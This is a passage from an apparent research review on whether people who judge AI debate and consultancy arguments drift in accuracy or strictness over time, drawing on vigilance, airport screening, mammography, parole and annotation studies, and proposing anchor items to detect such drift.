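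A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback, and all the groups declined at similar rates. These students had scored higher on reasoning tests than those in the earlier experiments. When the researchers combined data across experiments, feedback helped low scorers a great deal and the highest scorers hardly at all. The difference in ability may explain why feedback didn't help at the new campus, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and ability was not the only difference between the campuses. The failed replication also weakens the case against depletion.

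Robison and colleagues suspect that feedback works because people don't notice their own performance slipping. They doubt that it works mainly by motivating people, since students with and without feedback reported the same motivation during the task. But they measured motivation during the task only in the third experiment, where feedback had no effect, so the comparison is weak evidence about why feedback works.

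If the results of the first two feedback experiments carry over, judges who get no feedback, as in the main test by Khan and colleagues, should decline faster than those who get it after every case, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. Feedback during training may not be enough to prevent the decline. Robison and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who had trained with feedback were better at spotting improvised bombs in a later test without it, but still got worse as the test went on.

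There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Judges are often chosen for their ability, so they may be more like the students who gained nothing from feedback. They also rate their confidence in each verdict, and in an older experiment, people who rated their own performance declined less, much as if they had received feedback. But rating confidence in one verdict is narrower than rating overall performance. A judge can be rightly unsure about a case without realizing that she has read the last ten less carefully.

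### From clock hands to arguments

Judging an argument differs from watching a clock hand in several ways, and most of them should make the decline smaller.

| Feature | Clock test | Judging AI arguments | Expected decline, compared with the clock test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of targets | At most 1 in 100 | About half the arguments in most experiments, probably fewer in real use | Smaller in experiments, less so in real use |
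| Event rate | 60 jumps a minute | One verdict in about nine minutes | Smaller |
| Control over pace | None | The judge can slow down or reread | Smaller, unless she skims |
| Memory load | One standard jump | Earlier claims and a sense of what a sound argument looks like | Larger, especially in consultancy |
| Interest | Very little | Varied cases, at least at first | Smaller |
| Reasoning | Very little | A great deal | Unclear |

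According to one explanation, rare targets encourage caution because people begin by expecting too many targets, then respond less and less until their responses match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this. They also describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that were targets from 2% to 36%. People became more cautious over time, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

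A judge who knows that half the arguments in an experiment are wrong has little to adjust to. But if someone supervising a deployed model that is right 95% of the time starts out expecting one wrong answer in four, experience will teach her to object less often. This is partly sensible, since a larger share of her objections would be mistaken when errors are rare, but she will also let through more of the wrong answers that do occur. Training on frequent errors might help. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practised with frequent targets did better in later tests, even when the targets had become rare.

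The slow pace of judging is a reason to expect little loss of sensitivity. In Parasuraman's scheme, a fast task has at least 24 events a minute, and in one of his experiments even the slow condition had 15. Judges work far more slowly, even if every sentence of a debate counts as an event. A judge who takes nine minutes to read a 900-word transcript, with 20 words to a sentence, reads five sentences a minute.

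A judge whose mind has wandered can also reread the paragraph, so a lapse may slow her down without making her less accurate. A misleading quotation stays on the page, unlike a double jump of the clock hand, which is over in an instant. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people stay more vigilant when they control the pace. But the judge will only reread if she notices the lapse and thinks rereading is worth the effort.

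Memory load is likely to matter more in consultancy than in debate. Vigilance researchers distinguish simultaneous tasks, in which everything to be compared is in view, from successive tasks, in which people compare what they see with a remembered standard. A debate judge can compare the two arguments on the page, but a consultancy judge has only one argument and must compare it with her own sense of how an honest one would look. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues fits the idea that comparing from memory is harder to sustain. Among slow tasks with letters, numbers or other symbols, the effect size for lost sensitivity averaged 0.78 in three successive conditions and was zero in the only simultaneous one. Four conditions are very little evidence, and even these slow tasks were much faster than judging.

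Interest in the arguments should help if attention declines because people get bored or because effort becomes harder to sustain. Hemmerich and colleagues describe Hancock's argument that attention declines because somebody else makes people keep watch. If so, the attention of judges who choose their own hours should decline less. But judges may lose interest, because the fortieth debate about a science-fiction story in the same format is unlikely to be as absorbing as the first.

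The demands of reasoning are the hardest feature to assess because vigilance tasks rarely require much reasoning. One of the closest laboratory studies is *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. Participants saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether they came from a group with a normal average or from an unusual group, which supplied 20% of the sets. In the last four minutes, participants lapsed more often than in the first four and, when guessing, said "unusual" less often, but their estimates of the average also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, so their responses changed little overall. Practice and tiredness can offset each other in the same way for someone judging arguments.

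Other studies of symbolic tasks disagree. Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which people watched pairs of digits. Detection declined over time when a simple rule defined the target and improved when the rule was more complex, but a later team could not reproduce the improvement. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, performance stayed stable on tasks that had become automatic after hundreds of practice trials, and declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Weighing an unfamiliar argument will always need deliberate effort, which suggests that even experienced judges will remain vulnerable to this decline.

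In the longest experiments with complex displays, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. The participants' performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout.

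## Do trained professionals get worse over hours of inspecting and deciding?

Airport security officers and breast-screening specialists search images for rare targets, which is closer to judging AI arguments than watching a clock hand is. The image stays on the screen, they have some control over the pace, and the evidence is often ambiguous. In large studies of both groups, people generally decide faster and flag images less often the longer they work without a break. In some studies they also catch slightly fewer targets, but a stricter standard for flagging an image seems to explain most of this decline.

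### X-ray screening at airports

Airport screeners check an X-ray image of each bag and either clear the bag or send it to be searched. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up, so many airports use software that inserts fake threats into a small share of the images and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. These planted items let researchers measure hit rates during ordinary work. False-alarm rates are harder to obtain because many systems don't record whether a rejected bag was harmless.

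European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of images at a stretch. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, had permission to exceed that limit. For four months at one airport, they randomly assigned some screeners to work for up to 60 minutes at a stretch and others to keep to the usual 20. They analyzed only those who completed at least eight sessions, 22 screeners with the longer limit and 19 controls.

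The longer sessions did little harm. The two groups caught almost the same share of fake threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Among screeners with the longer limit, the hit rate fell over a session only when bags came quickly. For a typical screener with a workload one standard deviation above average, the fitted model predicts a hit rate of about 84% at an average point in the session and about 81% one standard deviation of time later. The researchers classed the pace as high for only 15% of images. At every pace, screeners sped up a little and rejected slightly fewer bags as time passed.

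The study is limited as a test of a full hour of screening, because sessions averaged 35 minutes and screeners could stop when they felt tired. Anyone still working after 50 minutes may have been unusually alert that day. Screeners noted a reason of their own for stopping in only 129 of 1,170 sessions, but they recorded any reason at all in just 436. In a survey afterwards, 15 screeners said it became difficult to continue after an average of about 39 minutes. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the hit rate at a fast pace fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

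A much larger data set shows a smaller decline. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analyzed 642,035 decisions about fake threats, made by 1,482 screeners over two years. They compared the same screeners working at the noisy checkpoint and in a quiet room elsewhere. Hit rates fell during a session at about the same rate in both places. An extra standard deviation of time on task lowered a typical screener's hit rate from about 86.9% to 86.6%, whereas working in the quiet room raised it by 1.1 points.

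Differences between screeners were far larger than the effect of time on task. In the fitted model, a screener one standard deviation above average catches about 92% of the fakes, and one who is one standard deviation below catches about 80%. An airport would gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from shortening these sessions. But the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the comparison may not hold over several hours.

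As a session went on, screeners spent less time on the fakes they missed but about as long as before on the ones they caught. This suggests they gave up searching sooner. Both teams favor Rubinstein's (2020) theory that people save effort by searching more briefly, which turns up fewer reasons to reject a bag. A debate judge who closes a case after one round may be saving effort in the same way.

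Few studies of screeners cover several hours. In one by Ghylin and colleagues, as summarized by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks in a laboratory. After the first hour, they were faster, caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms. This pattern suggests that they became less willing to report a threat, rather than less able to tell threats from harmless items.

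Working at night has a different effect. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues examined about four million responses from 1,437 screeners. They compared screeners working at the same hour who had started their shifts at different times, so that changes in passengers and baggage through the day would not distort the results. Screeners caught about 95% of fake threats whether they started at night, in the early morning or on a standard morning shift, after six. The false alarm rate, normally about 14%, was 0.3 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early shifts than on standard morning shifts. If the hit rate really was unchanged, the larger increase would lower d′ by only about 0.02.

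The body clock affected how fast screeners worked, but had no clear effect on their hits or false alarms. This is some reassurance that odd hours don't make people less accurate in a job where they rotate between tasks about every 20 minutes. But the researchers did not analyze time since the last break, so the study is weak evidence about long sessions.

Making the task more active does not seem to stop people from becoming more reluctant to flag problems. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* (Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which 695 members of the public searched simulated bags for 20 or 30 minutes. Some saw two fixed views of each bag, and others could rotate it and zoom in, as newer airport scanners allow. The interactive version made people slower and more accurate. In both versions, people gradually sped up and called more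 bags safe, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. There was no sudden collapse in performance, and overall accuracy was no worse with the 30-minute limit.

These participants were not trained screeners, and the results exclude about a third of the people who started, including some who quit, rushed or scored below chance. The experiments therefore describe those who kept trying. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that letting judges question the AI debaters would keep the judges' standards steady.

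### Breast screening

In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Both readers normally work through a batch of about 35 women in the same order, so if attention fades towards the end, they will be at their weakest on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it would help to have the two readers work in opposite orders. The randomized trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centers.

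The researchers hoped that the two readers would find 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women if they worked in opposite orders. Pairs working in opposite orders found 8.8 per 1,000, and pairs working in the same order found 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more per 1,000, which excludes the hoped-for gain. Order also made no difference to recalls or to disagreements between readers. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but order made no difference at the 16 centers that hid it either.

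Each reader's work could change during a batch even if changing the order didn't help, so the researchers also looked at first readers alone. These readers recalled 6.4% of women at the first position in a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth. Their chance of finding a cancer hardly changed, with an odds ratio of 0.987 between the two positions (95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one center, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

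Batches of 35 are short, but many readers did several in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's data, joining batches that a reader had completed without a 20-minute pause between them. They could then follow readers through 200 cases, which takes two hours at the median pace. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result, some of which the readers may have missed.

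Over those 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Breaks partly reversed both changes. After at least eight hours away, readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session, and they recalled fewer after a shorter break.

The trial's design makes this unusually good evidence about cause. When two readers examined the same batch in opposite orders, recalls fell over the batch in both orders, so easier cases at the end can't explain the drop. The drop also remained in an analysis of only sessions of at least a given length, so it did not arise because readers who recall few women choose to work for longer.

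Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers become more accurate with time on task, since false alarms fell and they found no significant change in cancers detected. The evidence on cancers is less reassuring than this suggests. For every five further cases, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. That looks like no change at all, but 200 cases contain 40 such steps:

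0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

The best estimate is therefore that readers find about 8% fewer cancers by the end. Compounding the interval's limits in the same way gives a range from about 21% fewer to 3% more. There may be no loss, or there may be one large enough that a screening program would want to prevent it.

In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a loss in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The radiologists found 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth reading after a break and 3.6 at the two-hundredth, a drop of 10%. The estimated drops in the two countries are about the same size, although only one is statistically significant.

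The Norwegian figures can also be used to separate ability (d′) from standard (c). The first two columns of results below come from the researchers' model, with the percentage of harmless cases flagged calculated as 100% minus specificity. The last two are d′ and c, calculated from the first two.

| Position since last break | Cancers flagged | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
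| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Nearly all of the change is in the radiologists' criterion, meaning how suspicious a case had to look before they flagged it. By the three-hundredth case they flagged six fewer of every hundred cancers, but could still tell cancers from harmless cases almost as well as at the start. The invented consultancy judge who drifted towards leniency changed in the same way.

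The Norwegian data have two weaknesses. A cancer counts as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, so the data omit cancers that both overlooked. The order of cases was also not random. The first few positions contained far more cancers than the rest, probably because colleagues had pointed out suspicious cases to be read first. The model excludes the first three positions, but milder sorting may remain.

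Readers don't necessarily apply a better standard when they are fresh. By the English estimates, reading 1,000 women's mammograms at the two-hundredth position instead of the first would lead to about 14 fewer recalls and perhaps 0.6 fewer cancers found. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy woman. People judging AI arguments face a similar trade-off between accepting bad arguments and rejecting good ones, so an experimenter who sees rejections fall during a session can't assume that the early verdicts were right.

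### Parole rulings and medical advice

Judging AI arguments is more like deciding parole than reading X-rays, because people who decide parole weigh each case for several minutes and may hear a lawyer argue it. Parole is also harder to study than X-ray reading, because nobody knows which parole rulings were correct.

The best-known study is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. Favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. According to National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*, sessions varied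 in length, so the lowest figures come from relatively few cases, and on most days approvals did not fall quite to zero.

Many people took this as proof that tired or hungry judges default to the easy answer of refusing parole. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected the same year, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and it usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Prisoners without a lawyer won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Approvals would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never tired.

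On those figures, hearing prisoners with lawyers first can explain only part of the drop. Going from all prisoners having lawyers to none having them would lower approvals from 35% to 15%, but approvals fell from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

The timing of the breaks may also have exaggerated the apparent effect of fatigue or hunger. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavorable ones about five. If a judge wants to eat at noon and can tell from the file that the next case will be long, she may leave it until after lunch, so the last cases of the morning will be mostly quick refusals. Andreas Glöckner simulated this kind of planning in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of fatigue or hunger.

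The parole data show that rulings varied with a case's position in the session, but not how much of this was due to fatigue, hunger or scheduling. To find out, an experimenter would have to randomize the order of cases and fix the breaks in advance. Even then, without known correct rulings, a fall in approvals would show only that the judges' standard had changed, not that they had become less accurate.

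Experiments on AI arguments could have the same problem with breaks. If a judge stops for the day whenever the next transcript looks long, the last cases in her sessions will be unusually short. She might then seem to speed up as she tires, even though she handles each case as she did in the morning.

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson and colleagues studied how staff at a national telephone advice service judge how urgently callers need medical care. Callers reach whichever staff member is free, so difficult cases should not cluster just before a break, as they might in a courtroom. The researchers found no support for decision fatigue, and their statistical tests supported the hypothesis of no effect.

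This is stronger evidence about cause than the parole study, because the people deciding had less control over the order of their cases. But it comes from a single service whose staff follow established procedures. Steady urgency ratings also do not prove that the staff were equally accurate throughout, because a more careful or more hurried conversation could lead to the same rating.

### Why declines at work tend to be smaller

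Performance often declines more in the laboratory than at work, and skill is one likely reason. Readers in the English program must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and take an annual test. People who can't keep up have many chances to leave. Experimenters may also select their judges of AI arguments, but they give them far less practice. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study averaged about 300 verdicts each over the whole project. Airport screeners also get immediate feedback, which some paid judges do not.

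Control over the pace probably also matters. Mammogram readers can look for as long as they need. Airport screeners can lose that freedom under a heavy load, and in the four-month study their hit rate fell only then. Paid judges usually set their own pace too, but an employer who paid them per verdict or gave them a daily quota could take away much of this protection.

Breaks may help in a similar way. They also remove a reader's most tired hours from the data, and the same can happen when judges of AI arguments choose when to work.

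The biggest difference between these professionals and paid judges may be the stakes. A missed tumor can kill someone, whereas a wrong verdict about a science-fiction story harms nobody. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments and in the clinic. Backmann and colleagues describe test sets of 60 to 100 chest or bone images on which radiologists caught fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, although they showed no such change on shorter sets of mammograms. If trained radiologists get worse when nothing depends on the answer, paid judges in an experiment could too. Someone whose verdicts decide whether a real AI system goes into use faces stakes more like a clinician's.

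In a simulated task that Godwin and colleagues describe, professional airport screeners also became less willing to report targets when targets were rare and more willing when they were common. Experiments in which half the arguments are wrong may therefore miss a similar shift that would appear in real use.

It is also unclear whether a reader's standard shifts with time worked or with the number of cases read. Much of the fall in recalls came within the first 40 mammograms, which take less than an hour to read. At nine minutes per verdict, 40 debates take six hours. If the number of cases matters more, few judges of AI arguments will judge enough debates in a day for their standards to shift that much. If time matters more, their standards could begin to shift before they finish their sixth debate.

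## What happens to annotators' and examiners' standards over hours and weeks?

Annotators and examiners apply written criteria to what people have written or said, so their work is closer to judging AI arguments than X-ray screening is. Over several weeks, a small group of annotators can come to disagree far more. Trained examiners seem steadier, although a few drift. A change in the mix of cases can also shift standards, even when nobody is tired.

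### The Setswana tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a language spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. The software recorded the time of every label.

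The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. With five labels, people choosing at random would agree 20% of the time, so

κ = (observed agreement − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. In plainer terms, two annotators gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% of the time at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. The figure for the whole project, 0.76, counts as "excellent" by the usual convention and gives no hint of any of this. The researchers also cite an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets in which agreement fell from batch to batch, though nobody looked into why.

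As the weeks passed, the annotators' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice batch to under nine by the sixth batch. But the biggest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and speed had levelled off by the time agreement dropped in the fifth. Annotators also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about. Practice would be enough to explain the faster work, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a judge's verdicts are getting worse because she is speeding up.

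Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The trend was clearest in two of the three annotators, who also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onwards. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. It could be, but run length also depends on how common each label is. If the tweets come in random order and an annotator considers each one separately, her average run will be about

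1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label)

If three labels are equally common, runs of the same label average 1.5 tweets by chance. If 60% of labels are neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average is 1.85. An annotator who drifted towards calling more tweets neutral would therefore produce longer runs even if she gave every tweet her full attention. Runs could also lengthen because people pull each score towards the ones they have just given. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports evidence of this effect among essay markers.

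The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within about 48 hours, or even label together in live sessions.

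The table fits that explanation poorly. Standards that slip over days should produce a gradual decline, but κ drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passes a minute and then stays level for up to a day. The top row is also surprisingly large, at 901 tweets. Three people working separately at 9 to 20 seconds a tweet would have to start together and keep pace to reach the same tweet within the same minute that often. The students may sometimes have sat together and talked about the hard ones. This is only a guess, because the researchers describe the work as independent and the annotators had no access to each other's labels. If it's right, some of the later "decline" reflects how much the students agreed when they weren't conferring.

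The effect of the time gaps is also hard to separate from that of the academic calendar. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a teaching quarter, when students have many tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester. Busy students might both spread their work out and take less care over it, in which case the gap itself would do no harm.

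The study is good evidence that agreement can fall a long way, but weak evidence about the cause. Fatigue should build within a sitting and ease after rest, but the analysis compares batches. If one annotator's standards drifted, their labels should shift relative to the others' on the same tweets, most likely between negative and neutral. Confusion between those two labels accounted for 1,448 of the pairwise disagreements, and the next most common confusion, between positive and neutral, accounted for 420. The tweets in the later batches may also have been harder. Tweet length and the certainty that a tweet was in Setswana made almost no difference to agreement, but neither measures irony. The team has released the labels and timestamps, so someone could check most of this. On the published figures, contact between annotators followed by deadline pressure explains the pattern at least as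 well as fatigue does.

### Hours of labelling and marking

Within a single sitting, the early changes are mostly improvements. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) reports that the time people need per item drops quickly at first and then levels off, and that several crowdsourcing studies found labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. The paper's data came from 44 students who labelled 50, 150 or 500 tweets about a presidential debate. To keep fatigue out of the results, the analysis left out the later tweets of the students who had labelled the most. That was reasonable for a study of tweet difficulty, but a decline would have been easiest to see in those tweets.

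Henley and Piorkowski (2024) state in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they give no data to support this. In their study, ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for two periods of 25 minutes, in appointments that lasted about 75 minutes including training and questionnaires. Nobody labelled for an hour, and all ten completed more labels in the second period than in the first. Measured effects are scarce, so Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated annotators and assumed that their performance worsened by 2% or 4% when they were tired.

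In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) ran an experiment with 72 people who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The raters worked under four schedules that differed in the length of the working day and the time spent scoring without a break. Of the roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 were planted items with scores fixed in advance, which gave a direct measure of accuracy.

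Raters with shorter days or shorter stretches between breaks were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour stretches. However, overall accuracy was high, and the four schedules averaged only about 18 raters each, so a few unusually good raters could have helped one schedule do best.

This result is more useful for planning debates than the remark about an hour, because the raters listened to an argument or explanation, applied criteria to it and had their accuracy checked, and because the researchers set the hours. It suggests that six hours of judging in a day can be manageable with real breaks. It doesn't show that two-hour stretches are best, and scoring a recording against a familiar rubric is probably less tiring than following two advocates who contradict each other.

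Learning may also end sooner for examiners. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 experienced English teachers scored TOEFL recordings before training, then 100 more in each of three sessions after it. Training brought their scores closer to the established ones, but further experience seemed to add little. So if an examiner's scores change in the third week, learning is not the first explanation to consider. People who judge AI arguments have no settled rubric like the TOEFL's, so they may keep learning for longer.

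### Separating a severe examiner from a weak script

When an examiner's average score falls from Monday to Thursday, either she has become harsher or Thursday's essays were worse. Psychometricians separate these with the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the joint result of the essay's quality and the examiner's severity. In the version by Uto, severity can differ from day to day:

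ln [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = 1.7 × (θ − β_t − d_k)

The left side is the log odds that the examiner gives a score of k rather than the score just below. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay and β_t is the examiner's severity on day t. The term d_k is how reluctant she is to take that step up the scale, since some examiners avoid the top or bottom marks. The constant 1.7 only brings the curve close to the cumulative bell curve.

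Ten ordinary markers scored the same 134 essays over four days, a quarter each day, in a different random order for each marker. Most of them barely moved. One went from a severity of 0.44 on the first day to −0.02 on the third. For the same essay, her odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores therefore rose by a factor of

e^(1.7 × 0.46) ≈ 2.2

For one marker, an essay that had an even chance of the higher score on the first day would have had about a 69% chance on the third. Another marker's severity varied from day to day with no steady trend, and two others became harsher after the first day and then stayed at that level.

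The model can separate an examiner's severity from the quality of the essays only because other people marked the same essays. If her third-day essays get ordinary scores from everyone else and high scores from her, she has become lenient. The random orders matter too, because if all ten examiners had marked the same essays on the same day and become lenient together, the essays would have looked better. The estimates are less reliable when each essay has few examiners, so Uto assumes that an examiner's severity today is probably close to yesterday's. In simulations with two examiners per essay, this assumption reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28.

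Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the group's average. In the Setswana project, the annotators moved apart. One difference is that the essay raters had leaders who received reports on severity and passed on feedback. Some of the convergence may be a statistical artefact, though, because raters who look extreme in one period do so partly by chance and tend to look less extreme in the next.

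These models apply directly to people who rate AI. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries, most of them by AI models, in an OpenAI dataset. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Adjusting for this changed the ranking of the AI models, although some of the change had already appeared under a simpler model with no rater terms. Their analysis estimates one severity per rater for each AI model and has no term for time, so it can't detect drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets both severity and consistency change over the sequence of a person's ratings. That would suit long judging sessions, since falling consistency looks more like fatigue and changing severity looks more like drift.

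Applied to verdicts, a severe judge is one with a low criterion, c.

### When wrong arguments become rarer

A judge's standard can shift even when the judge isn't tired. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, blue dots became rare after the first 200, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. A second group, for whom blue dots stayed equally common, judged the last 200 dots as they had judged the first 200. Both groups judged the same number of dots, so tiredness cannot explain the difference.

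The shift appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or told or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

In the experiment closest to judging arguments, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether each of 240 proposed scientific studies should go ahead. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for one group, and by the end its members were rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than at the start. The group that saw a steady mix of proposals throughout did not change how often it rejected ambiguous ones.

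This seems to contradict the vigilance research, in which rare targets make people more cautious about responding. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They repeated the dot task, analysing data from 51 people, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. In both cases the criterion shifted while d′ stayed about the same.

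They propose that people monitor whatever they can see of their own behavior. Someone without feedback notices that she keeps saying no, so she starts to say yes more often. If she gets feedback, she notices that most of her mistakes are false alarms and becomes more careful about saying yes. The order of the conditions also mattered. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback did not widen their definition when the feedback stopped.

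A judge who reviews single answers from an AI model that improves over several months may start to reject correct arguments because they are clumsy or oddly worded. Her situation resembles the condition without feedback, because real supervisors seldom learn which answers were right.

An example shows how such a shift could affect a judge's decisions, though the size of the shift is invented. At the start, 500 of every 1,000 arguments are wrong, and the judge rejects 84% of the wrong ones and 16% of the right ones, or 500 in all. Later, only 50 in 1,000 are wrong. If her criterion stays the same, she rejects 42 wrong arguments and about 150 right ones. If it falls by half a point, she rejects 47 wrong arguments and about 290 right ones, so she catches five more errors but rejects about 140 more right answers. Anyone who tracked the AI's progress by counting rejections would then see a drop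 from 500 to about 340, instead of the drop to about 190 they would have seen if her criterion had stayed the same.

Debate gives some protection, because one of the two answers is always wrong however good the AI becomes. Judges could still widen their definition of a misleading quotation as bad quotations become scarce. Most experiments keep the share of wrong arguments fixed, so they can't show how large this drift would be in real use. Instructions and pay did not prevent the drift in the dot task, which is a reason to doubt that reminding a judge of her old standard would restore it.

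### How anchor items reveal drift

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators relabel a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch. Because these anchor items stay the same, any systematic change in the answers must come from the annotator.

A hypothetical consultancy judge rejects 40 of 100 new arguments in her first week and 28 of 100 in her sixth. The AI may have improved, or she may have become more lenient. In both weeks she also sees the same 40 anchor items, half of which are wrong.

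| | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments rejected | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Wrong anchors rejected | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Right anchors rejected | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| c | 0 | 0.56 |

Her ability is about the same, but she now needs more evidence before she rejects anything. The anchors also make it possible to estimate how many of the new arguments were wrong. If w is that share, then in the first week

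0.85w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.40, so w ≈ 36%

and in the sixth

0.70w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.28, so w ≈ 35%.

The AI has hardly improved at all. Nearly the whole fall in rejections comes from the judge.

The direction of a judge's changes also helps distinguish a shift in her standards from carelessness. Suppose she changed her verdict on only five of the 40 anchors, each time from reject to accept. If she had merely become careless, she would usually make changes in both directions. But all five would go the same way by chance about one time in 16, so 40 anchors are barely enough to detect a shift of this size in one person.

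Unlike planted items, anchors can reveal drift even when nobody knows the correct verdicts. Without those verdicts, they show that the judge's standard has moved but not whether it has moved closer to the truth.

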